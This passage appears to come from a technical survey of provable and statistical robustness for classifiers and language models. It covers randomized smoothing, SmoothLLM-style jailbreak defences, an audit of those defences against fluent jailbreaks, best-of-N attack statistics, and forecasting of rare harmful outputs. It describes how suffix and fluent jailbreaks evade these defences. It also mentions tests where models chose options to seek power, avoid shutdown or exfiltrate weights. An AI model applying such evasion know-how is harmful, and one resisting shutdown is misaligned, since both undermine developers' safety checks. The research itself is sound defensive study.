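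The simulator model is therefore better suited to data from a complicated source that does not respond to the learner than to data from a person trying to cause failures. Smoothed learning, by contrast, allows any labels and inputs that depend on the learner's earlier behavior.

### Making failures hard to find

Unlike the learners above, a finished classifier cannot improve by seeing correct labels. It might still be safe if attackers lack the computing power to find the inputs on which it fails.

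For several simple distributions with many dimensions, researchers have proved that a small change turns almost any input into an *adversarial example*, an altered input that the classifier gets wrong. The proofs leave open whether an efficient attacker could find these examples. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that such an attacker can if the parts of the input are independent and the attacker may change a small share of them.

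In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg, Jha and colleagues constructed a task on which efficient attackers fail but attackers with unlimited computing power succeed. The attacker receives a random input with its correct label and may change a limited number of bits. It can also query the classifier and draw more examples. It wins if the classifier mislabels the altered input without flagging it as tampered with.

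The construction starts from any classification task and any classifier for it that small changes can fool. It adds two things to each input x:

- a digital signature of x, made with a new secret key that nobody keeps;
- the public key for checking the signature, written in an *error-correcting code*, which lets a reader recover the key even after someone has changed a fixed fraction of its bits.

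The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it labels x as the old classifier would. Otherwise it reports tampering.

An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature for the new version. Forging one under the existing key would break the signature scheme. The attacker could sign the altered input with a new pair of keys, but would then have to replace the encoded public key, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one works.

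For example, suppose the encoded key has 10,000 bits and can be recovered after 1,000 of them are changed, a signature has 512 bits, and changing five bits of x fools the old classifier. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs at most 517 changes, five to x and up to 512 to forge the signature. An efficient attacker limited to 1,000 changes can barely raise the classifier's error rate above its rate on ordinary inputs.

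Every input includes its own new key so that anyone can generate examples and the learner needs only data. If all inputs shared one key, someone would have to give the learner the public key separately, and nobody without the secret key could generate new examples.

Garg and colleagues also give a version for classifiers that must always output a label. Each input contains many copies of a signature, and its label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature to change the output from 0 to 1, and cannot alter enough of the input to damage every copy and change the output from 1 to 0. An attacker with unlimited computing power can replace one invalid copy with a forged signature, which makes the classifier wrong on half of all inputs.

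This protection works against an attacker who tampers with a signed input, such as a file in transit. It fails when the attacker composes the whole input, as a user does when writing a jailbreak from scratch, because the attacker can then create a key and sign anything.

A guarantee that holds only against efficient attackers also depends on problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. An attacker can easily check whether a small change to an input fools the classifier by running the classifier. Garg and colleagues show that, if inputs are efficient to generate, any substantial gap between what efficient and unlimited attackers can achieve would give a supply of puzzles whose solutions no efficient program can find. If P equalled NP, there would be no such gap. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as its hardness assumption, and some such assumptions have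 recently failed.

### When hardness works against the defender

The defender has limited computing power too. In 2018, the best known defence for a standard set of small images classified fewer than half of them correctly after tiny changes, while ordinary classifiers got more than 95 percent of the unchanged images right. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers four possible reasons for such failures: there may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet.

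They argue that data is not the main obstacle. If one of M candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to find a robust one grows only with log M, since a candidate that is not robust soon fails on some example. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the best fails under attack on 1 percent of inputs. About 140,000 examples, ignoring constants, are enough to find one that fails on at most 2 percent, but checking all the candidates one by one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

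They then construct a classification task where limited computing power prevents robust learning. The inputs look like Gaussian noise in almost every direction. In a few hidden directions the two classes are well separated, but they resemble Gaussian noise so closely that simple averages hardly reveal any difference. A classifier that uses the hidden directions is robust. Another feature makes the classes easy to tell apart, but a small change to the input can erase it, so an efficient learner can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail under attack.

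The proof covers *statistical query* algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Most common training methods work this way, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier for this task. The proof does not cover methods that compare individual examples, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for these methods too.

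*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from the same year, extends the result to every efficient learner, under a standard assumption in cryptography. In its construction, one class consists of random bit strings, and the other consists of strings from a generator that uses the product of two secret primes. A program that has the primes can easily tell the two classes apart, but no efficient program without them can do noticeably better than guessing.

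The generator's strings are so rare that a random string is almost never close to one. The two classes can therefore still be distinguished in principle even if an attacker changes a constant fraction of the bits. According to Bubeck and colleagues, a classifier with the primes built in can run efficiently and withstand changes of this size. The examples contain enough information to determine such a classifier, but no efficient learner can find it.

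The two lines of work differ in who needs the secret. In the signature construction, only the attacker would need the secret key, and nobody keeps it. In the tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, the defender needs the secret and has to recover it from data. Garg and colleagues add signatures to a task of the second kind. No efficient learner can then produce a classifier that withstands attackers with unlimited computing power, but there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers.

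These constructions prove that computational hardness can help the attacker or the defender, but the tasks are artificial. Garg and colleagues left open in 2019 whether a natural task such as image classification could have a classifier that is robust only because attacks are hard to compute. For a language model, such a guarantee would require a proof that finding a harmful prompt is as hard as, for example, forging a signature. But in Anthropic's tests, the automated attacker succeeded in most coding scenarios, so finding such prompts for that system was well within an attacker's computing power.

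## Making inputs smooth by adding noise

The guarantees so far depend on how attackers behave. A defender can instead supply the randomness by adding random noise to every input before the system processes it. The attacker then chooses the original input but not the noise added to it.

Suppose a system's inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, μ is uniform, and the defender shifts every input by a random amount, uniform over a range of width 0.1. As in the noisy threshold game, the shifted input is roughly 0.1-smooth, whatever the attacker submits. If the inputs that make the system fail have total probability one in a million under μ, each attempt succeeds with probability at most one in 100,000. Resubmitting a successful input doesn't help the attacker, because it receives fresh noise each time.

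Adding noise reduces accuracy on honest inputs. If the task is to tell whether a number lies above a cut-off, the noise pushes some honest inputs to the wrong side. When honest inputs are uniform, even a perfect threshold rule errs on 2.5 percent of them. Narrowing the noise to a width of 0.001 cuts these errors to 0.025 percent, but it also weakens the bound on the attacker to one in a thousand. An attacker can also aim for the cut-off, where the noise causes an error about half the time. The smoothness bound does not count such errors, because the rule correctly labels the noisy number it receives.

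Making text inputs smooth takes too much noise to be practical. A prompt of 168 characters from an alphabet of 100 is one of 10³³⁶ possible strings. If the defender replaces 16 characters at random, the result is one of at most about 10⁵⁴ strings, so σ relative to the uniform distribution is no larger than 10⁻²⁸². To give a useful σ, the noise would have to scramble almost the whole prompt. Images have the same problem. Practical methods therefore combine noise with an assumption that the attack either changes an honest input only slightly or depends on an exact sequence of characters.

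### Randomized smoothing for images

The first assumption leads to *randomized smoothing*, which Lecuyer and colleagues proposed as a provable defence for image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the best possible guarantee for it. The attacker may change an honest image in any way, up to a certain size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

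The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every colour value, runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies, and outputs the most common class. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The output then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. For s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

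The proof compares the noise around the original image with the noise around the altered one. Among all sets with probability p under the first distribution, the one whose probability increases most consists of all points beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. For a change of size m, its probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. In the example, the other classes start with a combined probability of 10 percent, which a change of size 0.3 can raise to at most 25 percent. Overturning the vote requires them to reach 50 percent, which takes a change of at least 0.64.

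This bound has the same form as the generalized smoothness of Blanchard and Kpotufe, with the noisy honest image as the base distribution. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. It can't be improved without further information, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same pA and pB would give a different output.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per photograph and left at most a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the largest certifiable radius at that confidence is about 3.8 times s.

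On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a *certified accuracy* of 49 percent, meaning that it classified 49 percent of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. It classified 67 percent of unaltered images correctly. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy further. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12 percent, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44 percent.

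### Where certified robustness stands now

Later work has raised these figures a great deal without changing the formula. One improvement is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and returns a distorted image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on distortions chosen to cause errors. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 74 percent at a radius of 0.5, 64 percent at 1 and 29 percent at 3. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could be off by about nine points.

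*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a certification method that calculates how noise spreads through an approximately linear version of the network. The method is almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing and certifies more images.

Some researchers avoid noise by building networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If one class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can alter the prediction. This guarantee always holds, whereas one based on sampled noise has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, its largest network has a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent, eight percentage points above earlier networks of this kind but far below the best results with noise.

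All these radii are small. A change of size 3 can alter every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by about two of 255 brightness levels, while replacing a 50-by-50-pixel patch can produce a change of size 87. The certificates protect against almost invisible tampering, but not against someone who composes the whole image.

### SmoothLLM's certificate

A person writing a jailbreak composes the whole prompt, so there is no unaltered original to measure a distance from. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead relies on a weakness of one kind of jailbreak. Automated attacks such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) append a nonsensical string of characters, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. These suffixes often stop working after a few random changes. On two small language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, changing only 10 percent of the suffix cut the attack success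 rate below 1 percent for some kinds of noise.

SmoothLLM protects a model as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fraction q of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy and have a judge decide which responses are harmful.
3. If more than half the responses are harmful, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the harmless ones.

The certificate assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix change. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Let α be the probability that a single noisy copy does not produce a harmful response. Under these assumptions, α is the probability that the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix, and the defence succeeds with probability

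Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. A tie counts as a success for the defence.

With N = 10 and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4 percent of the time. With α = 0.3 it succeeds only 15 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single noisy copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it can help the attacker as well as the defender.

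The result is very sensitive to k. The prompts that Robey and colleagues tested on Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, 95 of them in the suffix. Suppose the noise replaces 16 characters, or about 10 percent, with random ones from an alphabet of 100. On average about nine of the replacements fall in the suffix, which leads to these guarantees for ten copies:

| Changes needed to disable the suffix (k) | Chance that one copy is safe (α) | Chance that the defence succeeds |
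|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

For images, the defender measures pA on the actual input, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. By contrast, SmoothLLM's certificate calculates α from an assumed k, which the defender can't determine from a prompt. If an attack has a larger k, the guarantee may greatly overstate the protection. More noise would compensate but make legitimate prompts harder to understand.

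In tests, Robey and colleagues reduced GCG's success rate from 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2 to below 1 percent on both. The method was less effective against PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which another language model writes the jailbreak in ordinary prose. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but did much better on GPT-3.5. The method also made the model less accurate for honest users. With 5 percent noise and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

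### A certificate that allows for surviving attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after k changes. They found that the success rate declines gradually and does not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with random characters replaced, the success rate after k changes was close to

0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if it still works at most a fraction ε of the time when at least k of its characters are changed. The chance α that one copy is safe is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix.

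In the paper's example, the defender accepts an ε of 5 percent, and the fitted curve falls below that level at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, noise on 24 characters hits at least six suffix characters about 98 percent of the time. This makes α at least 0.93, so a vote among ten copies succeeds more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The choice of noise matters. When the noise replaced one continuous stretch of text, the fitted success rate levelled off at 4.3 percent. Bringing the rate below 5 percent would take 28 changes, but the noise in the example makes only 24.

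The weak point is the estimate of ε, which is defined for a single suffix but estimated from a success rate averaged over many. An average of 5 percent could mean that every suffix works on 5 percent of its noisy copies, so voting would stop nearly every attack. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 works on every copy. Voting would be useless against that suffix, and an attacker who found it could keep using it.

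Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. They tested only models with seven billion parameters, and caution that the fitted curves may not carry over to other models and attacks.

### A certificate based on the strength of the noise

Noisy prompts are hard for a language model to read, which explains much of the harm to honest users. *Semantic smoothing* rewrites each copy of the prompt instead of adding noise. The defence in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) paraphrases, summarizes or otherwise rewrites each copy while preserving its meaning, and then takes a vote. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two methods by adding noise to each copy and then rewriting it as normal text.

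Their certificate works for any defence that votes over randomly altered copies. To succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

For ten copies and a 95 percent success rate, this bound requires α to be at least 0.89. That is higher than necessary, since the exact binomial formula gives 95 percent at an α of 0.7.

A defender still needs to know α. Lin and colleagues avoid choosing a k by assuming that α rises with the noise level q at a rate of at least L. They call L a Lipschitz constant, although that term usually means an upper limit on how fast a function changes, and L is a lower limit. If undisturbed attacks always succeed, the required noise level for ten copies and a 95 percent success rate is about 0.89/L. With L = 10, changing 9 percent of the text is enough. With L = 1 it takes 89 percent, and if noise does not weaken the attack at all,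 no amount is enough. The certificate therefore depends on the assumption that noise defeats the attack, which is what a defender most needs to establish. Lin and colleagues argue that rewriting increases L because it changes more of the text, but they do not prove it.

In experiments, the new defence reduced the model's usefulness to honest users much less than SmoothLLM did. In a test of exact instructions, Vicuna followed 38.1 percent of the prompts correctly with no defence, 19.8 percent with SmoothLLM and 36.7 percent with the best version of the new defence. Protection varied with the kind of attack. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 95.2 percent to zero and PAIR's from 98 to 20 percent. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, fell from 80 to 38 percent.

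### Testing the assumptions on fluent attacks

PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are harder to stop because their harmful content lies in the text's meaning. In August 2026, the audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this difficulty directly by running six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and produced 13,800 evaluation records. An automated judge labelled the responses, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

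For each defence, they first wrote down the assumption behind it. They then worked out what pattern the results should show if fluent attacks violate that assumption, and fixed this prediction before looking at the data. Four of the defences alter or erase parts of the prompt:

- SmoothLLM assumes that changing a few characters disables the attack. If it does not, voting should leave the success rate at or above its undefended level.
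- Erase-and-Check deletes progressively more text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It is certain to test the bare harmful request if the attack is a suffix short enough to delete. If the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt, deleting more text should make no difference.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30 percent of the prompt, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote. If the visible text reveals the meaning, the model should reconstruct the attack.
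- Semantic smoothing assumes that rewriting removes the attack but keeps the meaning. If the attack is the meaning, it should survive.

With no defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Other four models | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
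| None | 24 | 56 | 0 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 0 to 4 | 15.2 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20 | 43 | 0 to 11 | 13.2 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36 | 28 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Semantic smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 16.0 |

No defence gave consistent protection. Erase-and-Check matched its prediction most closely. Its mean success rate was the same whether it deleted up to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the prompt, and the filter gave all shortened versions of a given prompt the same verdict, safe or unsafe. The result for semantic smoothing also fits, since both vulnerable models became more vulnerable.

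Self-Denoised Smoothing fits less well. It halved the attack's success rate on Granite, a drop too large to be chance, so hiding and refilling text must sometimes have removed something the attack needed. On Phi-4 the success rate rose by 12 points, though that could be chance.

The rise from 24 to 38 percent on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM is the audit's most worrying result, because it suggests a defence can make a model less safe. Pratap and colleagues suspect the noise leaves the request intelligible but disturbs the surface features the model learned to refuse. Voting could also contribute, since an attack that works on 70 percent of noisy copies wins a majority vote among ten copies about 85 percent of the time. But the evidence is not strong. Taken alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, and the audit made 30 such comparisons without correcting for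 their number.

The other two defences try to detect attacks without changing the prompt. A filter for statistically unusual text detected none of the attacks in 3,000 records. A monitor that checks whole conversations was tested on attacks spread over four turns, and it flagged only 12 percent of the 2,526 conversations in which the attack succeeded.

These results are consistent with SmoothLLM's theorem and the one behind Erase-and-Check, because the attacks fall outside their conditions. Noise works when it destroys something the attacker needs and an honest user does not, such as the exact characters of a suffix. A fluent jailbreak, like an honest prompt, only has to be readable to the model, so noise mild enough to preserve honest prompts also preserves the jailbreak.

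The audit did not run suffix attacks on the same six models, so it can't show how well the defences would have worked where their assumptions hold. Four of the models refused every single-turn prompt even with no defence in place, which left the defences nothing to improve there. The audit also did not tune its prompts to any of the defences, so an attacker who knew which one was in use might do better.

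## Attackers limited to a number of attempts

A service can count prompts whatever they contain, so a limit on attempts covers someone who writes a fluent jailbreak from scratch, which a limit on edits does not. The simplest attacker of this kind draws queries at random from a known distribution, submits them one after another and learns nothing from the failures. Picking the best of N such draws is 1/N-smooth, but testers can make sharper predictions if they measure how likely each attempt is to succeed.

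### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 0.01, this probability is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99.996 percent after 1,000. It never exceeds Np and is close to Np when Np is small.

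The formula applies even to an attacker who sends the same prompt every time, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0 and 27 percent. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful responses to more requests.

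### Why averages mislead

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 on half of all harmful requests and 0.00001 on the other half. After 1,000 attempts at each request, an attacker has broken nearly all of the first half and about 1 percent of the second, or 50.5 percent overall. The average p is about 0.005, and using that average in the formula gives 99.3 percent. To break 99 percent of the requests, the attacker needs about 390,000 attempts at each, but the formula gives only 920 when it uses the average.

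Using the average p to estimate an attacker's success rate over N attempts can overstate it but never understate it. The chance that N independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ᴺ, is convex in p, so its average over all requests is at least as large as its value at the average p. Easy requests raise the average p, but an attacker gains nothing by breaking them again.

The average is enough to calculate the chance of at least one success when the attacker picks a new request at random for each attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.005, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.3 percent. A developer who wants to avoid any failure can therefore use the average. To find out what share of requests will withstand a persistent attacker, the developer needs to know how p varies between requests.

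Estimating p separately for each request can cause the opposite error. A request with p = 0.001 has a 90 percent chance of withstanding 100 attempts. When it does, testers estimate its p as zero and predict that it will never break, although it has a 63 percent chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this error for three automated attacks on two language models. Predictions of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 12 percentage points and were almost always too low.

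They cut the error to 1.7 points by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) across requests, and fitting it to the results for all requests together. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−c), where c is smaller if more requests have a p close to zero. If 40 percent are unbroken after 100 attempts and c is 0.4, about 16 percent are unbroken after 1,000. Because attacks differ in c, their ranking can change with the number of attempts. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th attempt.

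*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker's success against chat models rises roughly as a power law with the number of random variations tried. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

### Forecasting the worst query

Fitting such a curve requires some successful attacks, and a developer about to release a model may not have seen any. Testers also try far fewer queries than users will send. Suppose testers score m queries by how close each comes to causing a failure, and users then send n queries from the same distribution. The worst of all m + n queries is equally likely to be any of them, so it is one of the users' queries with probability n/(m + n). For m = 1,000 and n = 90,000, there is a 98.9 percent chance that the worst result in use will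 be worse than any seen in testing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how much worse it will be. They start from each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model can refuse every query in a test and still have elicitation probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. From these they forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

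- The *worst-query risk* is the highest p among the n queries.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad response if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 100,000 queries and a p of 0.00005 for each, it is 99.3 percent.

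To extrapolate from m queries to n, Jones and colleagues use *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. They assume the shape called Gumbel, for which the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially. The forecast works as follows:

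1. Measure p for each of the m evaluation queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line to the score at which S = 1/n, and convert that score back to a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

For example, suppose the line shows that one query in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds 0.5 to the score, so one query in 100,000 should score above −1. Converting these scores back to probabilities gives a worst-query risk of about 0.0006 among 1,000 queries and about 0.07 among 100,000.

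To estimate the aggregate risk, they simulate n queries, using the measured values of p for common queries and the line for the rarest. They justify the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls during training, so the assumption needs testing.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries. Measuring a tiny p by sampling responses would have taken too much compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer word for word, which takes a single pass through the model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the worst-query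 risk for up to 90,000 queries and the aggregate risk for up to 500,000.

Another set of tests covered harmful choices in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different standing instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. It then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or move its own weights or important information elsewhere.

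The baseline in both sets of tests was a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a normal curve to the scores of all the evaluation queries and uses the tail of that curve. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
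| Dangerous substances, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Harmful choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Harmful choices, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The extreme-value method was more accurate throughout, but its errors were still large for dangerous substances. An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been off by much more than that.

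Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the extreme-value method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the baseline's by 0.08. The baseline's curve depends mainly on ordinary queries, and more of those add little information about the tail.

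A smaller test came closer to measuring real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and counted those containing a key term from the harmful answer. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. These probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling, which left less room for error. When no evaluation query had a p above 50 percent but some later query did, the method predicted this 75 percent of the time.

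None of these tests extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Popular chatbots receive billions of queries a day, so a forecast for one day's use from 1,000 evaluation queries would have to extrapolate by at least six orders of magnitude.

### When the tail is not straight

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors in these forecasts come from. One source is chance variation in the few highest scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low. The tail may also curve, and if the highest scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low.

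The most serious source is a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a deployment of ten billion prompts contains about a hundred of them. An evaluation of a million prompts probably contains none, in which case the line describes only the other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change of distribution cannot explain the error.

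A better forecasting method may not help, because a model's scores on common queries may carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model, training it so that the line fits its highest scores. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. They trained models of up to eight billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works on the largest models.

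### Estimating the risk of a single query

Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed answer as a substitute for the probability of any harmful response. Angell and colleagues estimate the latter directly with *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. Their procedure for a single query is:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity towards the unwanted behaviour.
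2. Have the unsafe version write k responses, and have a judge model decide which are harmful.
3. Give each harmful response x a weight of P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is its probability under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the unsafe version.
4. Add the weights and divide by k.

The result is correct on average because a response that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth as much.

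Suppose the original model responds harmfully with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely. Out of 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.0001. If testers instead sampled 500 responses from the original model, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful responses.

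The method works poorly if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the harmful responses that the original model gives. Those responses have very large weights, so the estimate depends on whether one happens to appear. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models' predictions, or by switching to the original model partway through a response. They choose the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

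In tests on harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. The method requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate.

Angell and colleagues then use the estimates for single queries to predict the worst of n. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose risk is at most τ. If the n queries are independent draws from one distribution, then

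P(highest risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

This is the formula for repeated attempts with 1 − F(τ) in place of p. If one query in 1,000 has a risk above 10 percent, a batch of 1,000 queries has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such query.

They estimate F(τ) as the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, this estimate is 1, and the formula gives zero risk for every n. The formula therefore cannot forecast a query worse than any in the evaluation, while the line of Jones and colleagues is meant to do this. In a test on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, the formula used 30 percent of the rewordings to make accurate predictions for the other 70 percent. But because the split was random, nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, so the predicted queries were not very new.

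### What a forecast guarantees

After m independent tests without a failure, the bound of about 3/m on the failure rate holds without any assumption about the tail. The chance of any failure in N further draws from the same distribution is then at most about 3N/m. Keeping that chance below 1 percent for a million draws requires 300 million tests without a failure.

Forecasting needs far fewer tests, but it assumes the tail follows the fitted line. If the tail does, the forecast bounds, within its statistical error, the chance of failure for N independent draws from the distribution the testers sampled. It gives no bound for queries an attacker chooses in any other way.

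The bound no longer applies once the query distribution changes, even when the change looks small. In tests by Angell and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, one request had a risk of about one in eight million, but an ordinary rewording raised it to 28 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the squared forecast error in the password game rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the evaluation used only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment used the others. They also proved that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough.

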